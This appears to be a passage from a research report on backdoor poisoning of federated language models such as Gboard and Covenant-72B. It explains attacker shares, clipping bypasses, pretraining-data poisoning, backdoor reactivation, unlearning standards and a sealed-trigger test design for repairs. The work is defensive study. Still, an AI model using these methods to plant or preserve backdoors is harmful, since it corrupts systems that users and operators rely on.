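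A backdoor may need fewer attackers than that kind of damage. In the word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the eight participants who manipulated their updates made up 0.01% of the total, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for such an attack. Poisoning data alone required 400 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' 0.1% limit for data poisoning.

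Later evidence doesn't settle the question for large language models. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports that poisoning up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy, but it tested models that detect security threats. In the language-model experiments described above, malicious clients made up about 6% to 40% of the federation. Those shares are implausible for a keyboard app but not for a group of hospitals, since one attacker among ten hospitals is 10% of the clients.

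Shejwalkar and colleagues considered manipulated updates unlikely in such groups, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found poisoned data completely ineffective there. But that finding is about accuracy, not backdoors like the one Zhao and colleagues planted using only poisoned data.

### How often an attacker takes part

A client in a small federation usually trains in every round. Gboard picks at least 6,500 phones per round and makes each one wait two to six days before it can take part again. In the next-word models that Xu and colleagues list, a phone could contribute to at most two to eight rounds, depending on the model, out of several hundred or several thousand.

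An attacker with many phones can still be present throughout. One US English model had an estimated population of 15 million phones and trained for 1,360 rounds. If the attacker controlled 0.1% of the phones, an average round would include six or seven of them. In the toy model from the ten-client example, with no clipping or noise and no resistance from honest training,

$$x_{1360} = 1 - 0.999^{1360} \approx 0.74.$$

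If each honest client instead shrank $x$ by a tenth per round, $x$ would settle near 0.01. So a tiny share of attackers could succeed over a long run, but only with a behaviour that ordinary typing doesn't train away. An odd suggestion after a made-up word might persist, but if it came after a common phrase, millions of people typing something else would weaken it.

The Covenant run is closer to the ten-client experiments. A participant whose update entered every round would have a weight of about 4%, and without resistance $x$ would reach 0.56 after 20 rounds. Each update would first have to pass a validator, a program that scores updates and chooses which to include. The validator measures whether an update improves predictions on small samples of text, and whether it helps more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. This should catch participants who do no work or copy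 others, but a backdoor that doesn't affect predictions on ordinary text could pass.

### Clipping and differential privacy

Gboard's training limits how much any phone can change the model. If $\Delta$ is a phone's update and $C$ the maximum length, the phone sends

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta\|}\right).$$

For the British English model, Xu and colleagues found that limiting update length to $C = 5$ worked well. If an attacker amplified an update to length 500, clipping would cut it back to 5, removing most of the advantage of manipulating updates. Covenant-72B uses a related safeguard, scaling each update relative to the median length so that no participant can dominate the average.

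The Gboard server then adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits each phone's contribution to at most $C$, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of roughly $7C$. Clipping and noise together provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on one participant. Google introduced it to stop models from memorising what someone typed, but it also prevents one phone from reliably planting a backdoor.

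The protection weakens quickly when phones act together. Xu and colleagues express the limit as a number $\rho$, where lower is stricter, and for a group of $k$ phones it becomes $k^2\rho$. The US English model has $\rho = 0.25$, so the limit for ten phones is 25, about ten times the level that the paper cites for the US census. For a thousand phones it is 250,000, which rules out almost nothing. When the limit is weak, the privacy guarantee no longer excludes a successful attack, though an attack could still fail.

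A more practical weakness of clipping is that the phone does it in the published algorithm, so an attacker who has replaced the phone's software could skip it. The server could check the length of each update itself, but not under secure aggregation. Google therefore also checks the phone. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that each phone sends a token that helps the server reject botnets and altered software. The token can't show whether the text on an unaltered phone is genuine.

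None of this covers the text a model is trained on before federated training begins. Google pretrained the Gboard models on public web pages, and anyone who poisoned those pages would avoid the limits on phones.

### What operators keep

Google's privacy rules would leave an investigator of the older Gboard system with very little evidence. Zhang and colleagues state that the service doesn't log individual updates or give anyone access to them. It also discards the integrity token and the phone's internet address before averaging. Engineers with permission can access the global model after every round, so they may be able to find when a behaviour appeared. But they couldn't use influence scores to trace it to a phone, because calculating those scores requires the updates that Google deleted.

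This is true even without secure aggregation, which only two of the models in the 2023 paper used. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that the complexity of secure aggregation limited its adoption, because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. The paper presents a version that needs only one message, but it is for collecting statistics, not training models.

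In Covenant-72B, by contrast, participants uploaded their compressed updates to online storage that all the others could read. Anyone in the run could have archived these updates, roughly 180 terabytes in total, and compared participants later. Pluralis collected measurements from each node, including the size of its gradients, and saved checkpoints of the run. But nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, so a suspicious node might have left long before anyone looked for it.

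### Training that outsiders can check

The newer Gboard system relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data secret even from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. According to *Confidential Federated Computations*, Google publishes the training program in a public log that is run by an independent non-profit and that nobody can alter without detection. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the log contains the program, then encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to read it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.

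Anyone can check this without a participating phone by reading the program in the log, rebuilding the supporting software from its source code and comparing its fingerprint with the published one. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes Google's first use of the approach, which was to find new words for Gboard. Google then extended it to training.

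Meta has used similar hardware. *Papaya* (2021) describes a federated learning system that publishes the code of the trusted program used in its secure aggregation and lets phones verify it before they take part. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) uses the same kind of check for collecting statistics.

For preventing poisoning, the most useful change in Google's system is that phones no longer send updates. The published program computes and clips the updates on the server, so a malicious phone can't amplify an update or skip the clipping. The phone can still upload poisoned text, and the program will process it as specified, so the public log will contain nothing unusual.

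The system also makes it harder for the server to cheat, but not impossible. Daly, Xiao and colleagues let the operator load extra information while the program runs, such as settings or a private method for processing each user's data. Outsiders can see how the program uses this information but not what it contains. They can still confirm that the privacy limit holds, but this does not confirm that nobody has planted a behaviour. The hardware also has weaknesses, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new ones.

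Protected hardware can also be used to check the clients. Daly, Xiao and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system in which the server verifies the code that each client ran before accepting its update. This would suit a group of hospitals, which could install the hardware more easily than millions of phone owners could. *Agora* describes a simpler check, in which participants' software packages are inspected when they join. Both checks are meant to detect altered software, not contaminated records.

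### The lack of confirmed attacks

No one appears to have publicly documented a confirmed case of poisoning in a deployed federated language model. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, draws on incidents, academic research and industry reports. Its cases come from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, and its abstract doesn't mention language models.

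How much this absence means depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned a particular deployed model. If the poisoning caused obvious damage, the operator might have a 90% chance of discovering and reporting it. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of an attack to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

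If a secret trigger reduced the chance of a public report to 5%, the same silence would lower the probability only to about 9.5%.

Even if systems like Gboard had been attacked, there would probably be few reports. A user who saw a strange suggestion would probably ignore it, random tests would rarely include the trigger, and a suspicious engineer would have no individual updates to examine. An operator that confirmed an attack might also keep it private.

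Attacks on these models may in fact be rare, because an attacker can do little with them. A keyboard model with a few million parameters can promote a word or a brand, but it can't write insecure code or give dangerous medical advice. Institutions with larger models probably have the most to lose from a backdoor, and they have published less about their systems.

### Rollback, replacement and recall

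An operator that discovers a backdoor can usually block its known effects before repairing the model. Google could remove a planted word from its keyboard's suggestions, and a company that hosts a chatbot could reject prompts containing the trigger. Such a filter takes effect within hours, but it misses other triggers and leaves the weights unchanged.

Rolling back to an earlier model is more thorough, provided that the earlier model predates the attack, but users lose any improvements made since. For German, Xu and colleagues found that users picked the federated model's suggestions 8% more often than those of the simpler word-count model it replaced, and a rollback would undo that gain. For US English, the new model was no better than its predecessor by this measure, so users would lose almost nothing.

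The privacy rules in Google's newer system make it harder to retrain without the attacker. In an example from Daly, Xiao and colleagues, a program releases a checkpoint every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can restart from rounds 200 to 205 but not from any earlier round, because releasing a second version of the same results could reveal more about the users. An operator who traced an attack to round 150 therefore couldn't rerun the training from there on the same uploads. The operator could start a new run from the checkpoint released in round 150, but would need fresh data from the phones.

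The old uploads would be of little use to investigators either. They expire after a set time, and only programs on the original list can read them, which would exclude a forensic program written after the attack. An operator could include a tracing program on the list from the start, though its results would have to meet the same privacy limits as the model.

An operator can replace only the copies of a model that it controls on users' devices. Google can send a new keyboard model to phones that accept updates, but phones that stay offline keep the old one. Anyone who has extracted the old model from the app also keeps it.

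The operator of an open model controls almost none of its copies. Lidin and colleagues released the intermediate and final checkpoints of Covenant-72B under an irrevocable Apache licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. If someone found a backdoor, the developers could publish a warning and a repaired version, but they couldn't delete downloaded copies or identify everyone who had fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned models might still contain the backdoor, since ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove it. The public intermediate checkpoints would help an investigation, because anyone could examine them.

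Pluralis takes a different approach that would make recall easier. It divides the model into seven stages, and each participant holds only one, so no contributor can keep a working copy. But contributors also can't test the whole model for backdoors, so they have to rely on whoever can assemble it.

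## How to test whether an attack has been removed

After repairing a poisoned model, an operator still has to decide whether to release it. Saying that the attack is gone can mean four things, each harder to support than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | The ASR with that trigger, next to a clean control's |
| No trigger of a stated type works | Tests of many triggers of that type, including some the repair team has never seen |
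| Nobody can tell the model from one that was never poisoned | Comparison with several models retrained without the attacker |
| The attacker's contribution has no remaining influence | A procedure that excludes the contribution, and a record showing that the operator followed it |

Published repair results usually support conclusions only about the known trigger. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an average attack success rate of 1% after repair, but 4% to 5% for one group of attacks aimed at the models' alignment. Without a clean control, it is unclear how much of that 4% to 5% was left over from the backdoor.

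For a claim about a type of trigger, such as made-up words, the sample size is the number of triggers tested, so testing the same trigger on more prompts doesn't extend the result to other triggers. If evaluators plant 20 randomly chosen made-up words and all of them fail after repair, the 95% upper bound on the share of such words that would still work is about 14%. Getting the bound below 5% takes about 60 triggers, all of which must fail.

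A standard benchmark is enough to check the repair of damage that appears without a trigger, such as a loss of refusals, provided that the repair's training data didn't include the benchmark's requests.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a repair erased the backdoor or that it only stopped the original trigger from activating it. Two 2024 studies of image models examined this.

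Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and repaired them with five published methods, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a very low level. They then trained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as had been used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for a dataset of 50,000 images with 5% poisoned.

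Training on a few triggered images restored the attack in models repaired by two of the best methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning. Their attack success rate (ASR) rose by about 82 and 85 points on average. Clean models kept a low ASR after the same training, so the images weren't enough to teach the backdoor from nothing, and the repaired models must have retained part of it.

The most durable repair used the exact trigger. Training the model on triggered images with the correct labels reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.3% in one set of experiments, and the ASR was still only 2.2% after further training. A repair that used a trigger reconstructed from the model was less durable, which suggests that an approximate trigger may be enough to suppress a backdoor but not to erase it.

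To find out why, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the poisoned model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

The blend is the repaired model at $t=1$ and the poisoned model at $t=0$. With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the blend was somewhat more than half poisoned. With the repair that used the exact trigger, the ASR stayed low until the poisoned model made up more than 80% of the blend. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer worked, which left the model close to one in which the backdoor still worked.

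Path-Aware Minimization, the paper's own repair method, addresses this by calculating each training step at a point partway back towards the poisoned model. Training therefore continues until the model behaves well at that point too. After the extra training, the ASR was 4.6% in the experiments where the exact-trigger repair had reached 2.2%. The paper states that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its table gives 7.5% for Tiny-ImageNet.

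An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues also found that small changes to triggered images could do this, raising the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. The first version of their attack fooled clean models too, so it showed only that image classifiers are easy to fool. They then changed the attack so that it no longer fooled clean models, and it still worked on repaired ones. Any test that searches a language model for new triggers needs to try them on a clean model as well, to rule out general jailbreaks.

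Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remnants inside the models. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activations were in different models. If $S_D$ is the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model in one layer, and $S_C$ is a clean model's, the score for that layer is

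$$\frac{S_D - S_C}{1 - S_C}.$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. With $S_D = 0.8$ and $S_C = 0.3$, the score is about 0.71. The score, averaged over all layers, stayed high for repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. A high score might only mean that the trigger still affects the model's internal activations without changing its output. But Zhu and colleagues also found that slightly altered triggers reactivated the backdoors, across nine attacks and eight defences.

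### Later evidence

Min and colleagues left language models to future work. The closest result since then is the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, in which a backdoor suppressed by pirate training came back without any triggered examples. This is more worrying for an operator than the image experiments because a repaired model will often go through more ordinary training.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied the relearning test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers repaired the model in several ways, then trained it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After the older repairs, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. After the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, the ASR rose much more slowly. This suggests that repairs can differ in how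 thoroughly they remove a backdoor, even when they all produce a low ASR at first.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't reliably judge a repair by whether it removes a backdoor the defender installed. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested the install-and-unlearn strategy on a model that retrieves documents for a search system. The defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, but the attacker's backdoor persisted.

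Relearning matters if training resumes while an attacker is still in the federation, or if honest clients hold contaminated text after the attacker has left. In Zhao and colleagues' evenly poisoned federation, every client had triggered examples, so ordinary training after a shallow repair would have repeated Min and colleagues' test by accident.

### Comparison with retrained models

The strictest test compares the repaired model with one trained the same way but without the malicious clients. If the two behave alike, any flaws left in the repaired model would have been there without the attack.

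One retrained model isn't enough for comparison, because the adapter's starting weights, the order of the examples and the clients chosen in each round vary randomly between training runs. Suppose a repaired model and a retrained one give different answers to 8% of test questions. If two retrained models also differ on about 8%, the repair has done well. If they differ on only 2%, the repaired model is unusual. The operator needs at least two retrained models to distinguish these cases, and more to estimate the normal variation.

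Testing a few models can still give misleading results. If the scores of three repaired and three retrained models come from the same distribution, there is a 10% chance that every score in one group will be higher than every score in the other. With five models in each group, the chance falls to 0.8%.

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, 2025) compare models after federated unlearning with retrained ones, and their method neutralised a backdoor in an image classifier. But their theory treats training as deterministic, so each dataset produces exactly one model. They acknowledge that changes in which clients participate make real federated training harder to reproduce. *f-FUM* (2026) reports the spread of its results after unlearning, which is more informative than a single number.

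### Which differences to measure

Distance between weights is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$BA = (BQ)(Q^{-1}A),$$

so two adapters can have very different matrices and still change the model in exactly the same way. Comparing the products $BA$ avoids this problem. However, a small difference in the product can still matter if it lies in the direction that a trigger activates.

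Differences in output are more useful. For each prompt, an evaluator can compare the probabilities that two models give to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

For a single score per model, such as the attack success rate (ASR) or the loss on one answer, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how much the distributions of scores differ between repaired and retrained models. It is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of repaired models and the share of retrained models that fall below that score. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

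The choice of test prompts matters more than the choice of formula for comparing models. A backdoored model may match a retrained one almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, so averaging over a large test set would hide the difference even if a few prompts contained the trigger. Evaluators therefore have to know the triggers and report results on triggered prompts separately.

Testing on the malicious clients' own data can also be misleading. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) points out that successful unlearning doesn't always make a model worse on the removed examples. If those examples resemble the rest of the data, a model retrained without them should still handle them well. The data of a malicious client that poisoned only a tenth of its examples would often resemble the rest in this way.

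If the operator missed one of two attackers, the repaired and retrained models might both contain the missed attacker's backdoor, and comparing them would still show a close match.

### A precise standard

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a definition that covers the whole distribution of models. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $S$ the part to remove and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning procedure. Then $\mathcal{U}$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

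$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, an outcome that occurs in 20% of retrained models must occur in between 18% and 22% of unlearned ones.

Let $R$ be the set of models in which the attacker's trigger works. If retraining never produces a model in $R$, then under this definition unlearning produces one with probability at most $\delta$. The operator doesn't have to know the trigger, because the definition covers every possible $R$.

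Canonicalization sets a similar standard for repairs. Goldwasser and colleagues define a strict version using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the unlearning definition also requires this distance to be at most $\delta$. For models that output numbers, a looser version requires the repaired model's output to be within a fixed tolerance of the clean model's on every input.

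The standard from Triantafillou and colleagues applies to a specific dataset and a specific part of it to remove, so success against one attack doesn't guarantee success against another. Canonicalization has to work whatever the attacker did. It also allows a reference other than a retrained model.

### What the standard costs to test

Nobody can check every set $R$, so Triantafillou and colleagues turn the definition into a guessing game. A test receives a model and guesses whether it came from unlearning or retraining. From the test's false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR), they estimate

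$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

With $\delta$ near zero, the estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ is 0 if the test's false positive and false negative rates are both 50%, and $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ if both are 10%. A low estimate doesn't prove that the true $\varepsilon$ is low, because a better test might distinguish the models more often.

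The researchers used this method to judge a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age. They measured 512 models of each kind during the competition and 1,024 in most of their later analysis. They also found that the most common measure, the difference in accuracy on the removed data, was a poor substitute. Several methods with similar accuracy differences scored very differently under the stricter test.

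Even 1,024 models may be too few to confirm a small $\varepsilon$. If the two error rates are equal, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to a test that is right 52.5% of the time. An 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from a coin toss would require roughly 1,600 models of each kind. No one will train that many copies of a large language model to check one repair. Comparing ten of each could reveal a serious failure, but finding no difference between the two groups would be weak evidence that the repair was complete.

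Triantafillou and colleagues note that evaluating an unlearning method can take more computation than retraining the model, which removes the reason to use the method. One option is to test the method thoroughly on a few federations and then apply it to others. This works only if the results hold in other federations, and *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type and setting of the poisoning attack.

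### Remaining influence

A model can behave well and still contain information from a removed client. Membership inference tests for this by guessing whether an example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. If the client's influence is gone, the guesses should be no better than chance.

Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN with membership inference, which involves guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. They applied it to image classifiers after an attack that lowered general accuracy. The guesses were right 52% of the time after FAUN, 48% after full retraining and 69% after FedEraser. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference between FAUN and FedEraser, because the repaired models had similar accuracies of 96.3% and 95.3%. Zhao and colleagues didn't report membership inference results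 for their backdoored models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues developed a more sensitive test that needs only one training run. They add random noise $\xi$ to some training examples and keep a copy of it. After unlearning, they calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each original example and measure its alignment with the noise:

$$I = \frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon_p\,\|g\|}.$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model no longer depends on the noise, $I$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the noise still influences the model, the average is higher.

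If the average is 0.5, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated noise would catch only about 3% of the marked examples. But the average over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.03, so it would clearly show the remaining influence.

The researchers used this test and three kinds of poisoning attack to evaluate eight unlearning methods on image and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, but none removed the effects of all the attacks. A federation could use the noise test by having a cooperative client mark its data and then leave. This would show whether the unlearning procedure works on that client, but not whether an earlier attacker's influence was gone, because the attacker's data contained no such marks.

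No measurement of the final weights can prove that a contribution had no influence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights, so the weights don't reveal which data produced them. The paper concludes that the operator has to use a procedure that guarantees removal and provide evidence of having followed it. In a federation, this could mean retraining from the base model and recording each step so that an auditor can recompute it.

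This last claim is often unnecessary for safety alone, because a model identical to a clean one is equally safe however it was made. A record of how the model was produced matters when the operator is legally required to erase a client's data, or when it is impractical to run enough comparisons to show that the model is equivalent to a clean one.

### A test design

The following design combines these results with those of the earlier experiments. It tests a repair method on purpose-built federations before anyone relies on the method for a real model.

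1. **Sealed triggers.** A third party runs the federations, chooses the triggers and keeps them secret. Before the repair begins, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that others can later check that it didn't change the triggers. The repair team receives only what a real server would have.
2. **Clean controls.** For each poisoned federation, the third party trains several models without the malicious clients, using different random seeds. It mixes some of them in with the poisoned models, and the repair team treats them all in the same way.
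3. **Unseen trigger types.** The triggers include words, phrases, topics and writing styles. The third party keeps at least one type out of any examples it gives the repair team for practice.
4. **Defence-aware attackers.** A separate team studies the repair method and tries to plant backdoors that survive it. Its backdoors also have to work before the repair, since hiding a backdoor can weaken it.
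5. **Further honest training.** After the repair, honest clients train the model for up to 100 more rounds. The third party measures the ASR at regular intervals, because a backdoor can fade and then return.
6. **Relearning speed.** The third party trains copies of the repaired models and clean controls on the same small sets of triggered examples. It records how many examples each needs to reach a chosen ASR, such as 50%.
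7. **Utility and false alarms.** The third party tests each client's ordinary tasks before and after the repair. It also counts how many clean controls the tests wrongly flag as poisoned.

A repair might make a model slower to learn anything new, so the relearning test needs a second comparison, for which the third party can teach each model a new trigger of the same type. If clean controls need about 400 examples to learn either trigger, but a repaired model needs 50 for the old one and 400 for the new one, the repaired model has probably retained part of the backdoor. If it learns both triggers more slowly than the controls do, the repair may only have made it harder to train.

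Steps 5 and 6 should use separate copies of each repaired model, so that the triggered examples don't affect the result of honest training. The third party could also blend the poisoned and repaired weights, as Min and colleagues did. Blending requires no training, but its value for language models is unknown.

The number of models tested limits what the results can show. If the tests flag none of 60 clean controls, the approximate 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate, $3/n$, is 5%. If they flag none of ten, the exact 95% upper bound is 26%.

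### What a positive or negative result means

The meaning of a test result also depends on how common poisoning is. In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 federated models, 1% are poisoned. The test detects 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

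Only about 15% of the flagged models (90 of 585) are poisoned, compared with about 0.1% of the cleared models (10 of 9,415). A flag is therefore enough reason to investigate further, but not to accuse a client or withdraw the model permanently.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 poisoned models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones that the first test flagged, so about 77% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. But the two tests may make the same mistake, for example if both react to the unusual vocabulary of a medical federation.

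The 90% detection rate is optimistic for a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the test detected only 30% of the poisoned models, about 0.7% of the models it cleared would be poisoned, barely less than the 1% before testing.

After a known attack, the probability that a model has a backdoor before testing is much higher. Suppose a repair removes the backdoor from 80% of poisoned models. Out of 1,000 repaired models, 200 still have a backdoor, and the original test, which detects 90% of backdoored models, misses 20 of them. It also clears 760 of the 800 successfully repaired models. About 2.6% of the cleared models ($20/780$) therefore still have a backdoor, roughly 24 times the rate in the first example. An operator should demand stronger evidence when checking a repair than when screening a model with no sign of attack.

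### What existing studies cover

Researchers have used most parts of this design, but in separate experiments and often on other kinds of model.

| Part of the design | Existing work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviours | AuditBench and other auditing games | One party trained each model; the task was detection |
| Clean controls and varied triggers | Hughes and colleagues | One party trained each model; the benchmark scores recovery of the trigger, not repair |
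| Defence-aware attackers | Biswas and colleagues | They tested screening during training, not repair |
| Further training after repair | The replication of *Sleeper Agents* | One party trained each model |
| Relearning speed | Min and colleagues; *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* | Image and vision-language models |
| Retrained models | Zhao and colleagues; Balordi and colleagues | Small federated classifiers |
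| Many random seeds | Triantafillou and colleagues | Image models trained without a federation |

The ToxScreen benchmark of Hughes and colleagues would be a good starting point for a new test. It includes clean controls and measures general ability on four standard benchmarks. For backdoors that suppress refusals, it also uses three sets of harmful requests held out of training. But its triggers are public, so the new test would need its own set of secret triggers.

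No published study appears to have repaired a hidden backdoor in a federated language model and then measured how quickly the model relearned it, compared the repaired model with several retrained without the attacker, or tested the repair with triggers that a third party had kept secret from the repairers. Ye and colleagues came closest to testing a repair in realistic conditions, but the damage they repaired appeared without a trigger.

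A small version of the missing experiment should be practical. Training ten poisoned models and ten clean controls, each for as long as the model that Ye and colleagues repaired, would take about 60,000 client training steps. The repairs, relearning tests and further honest rounds would add to this, but the adapters are small enough to store and copy easily.
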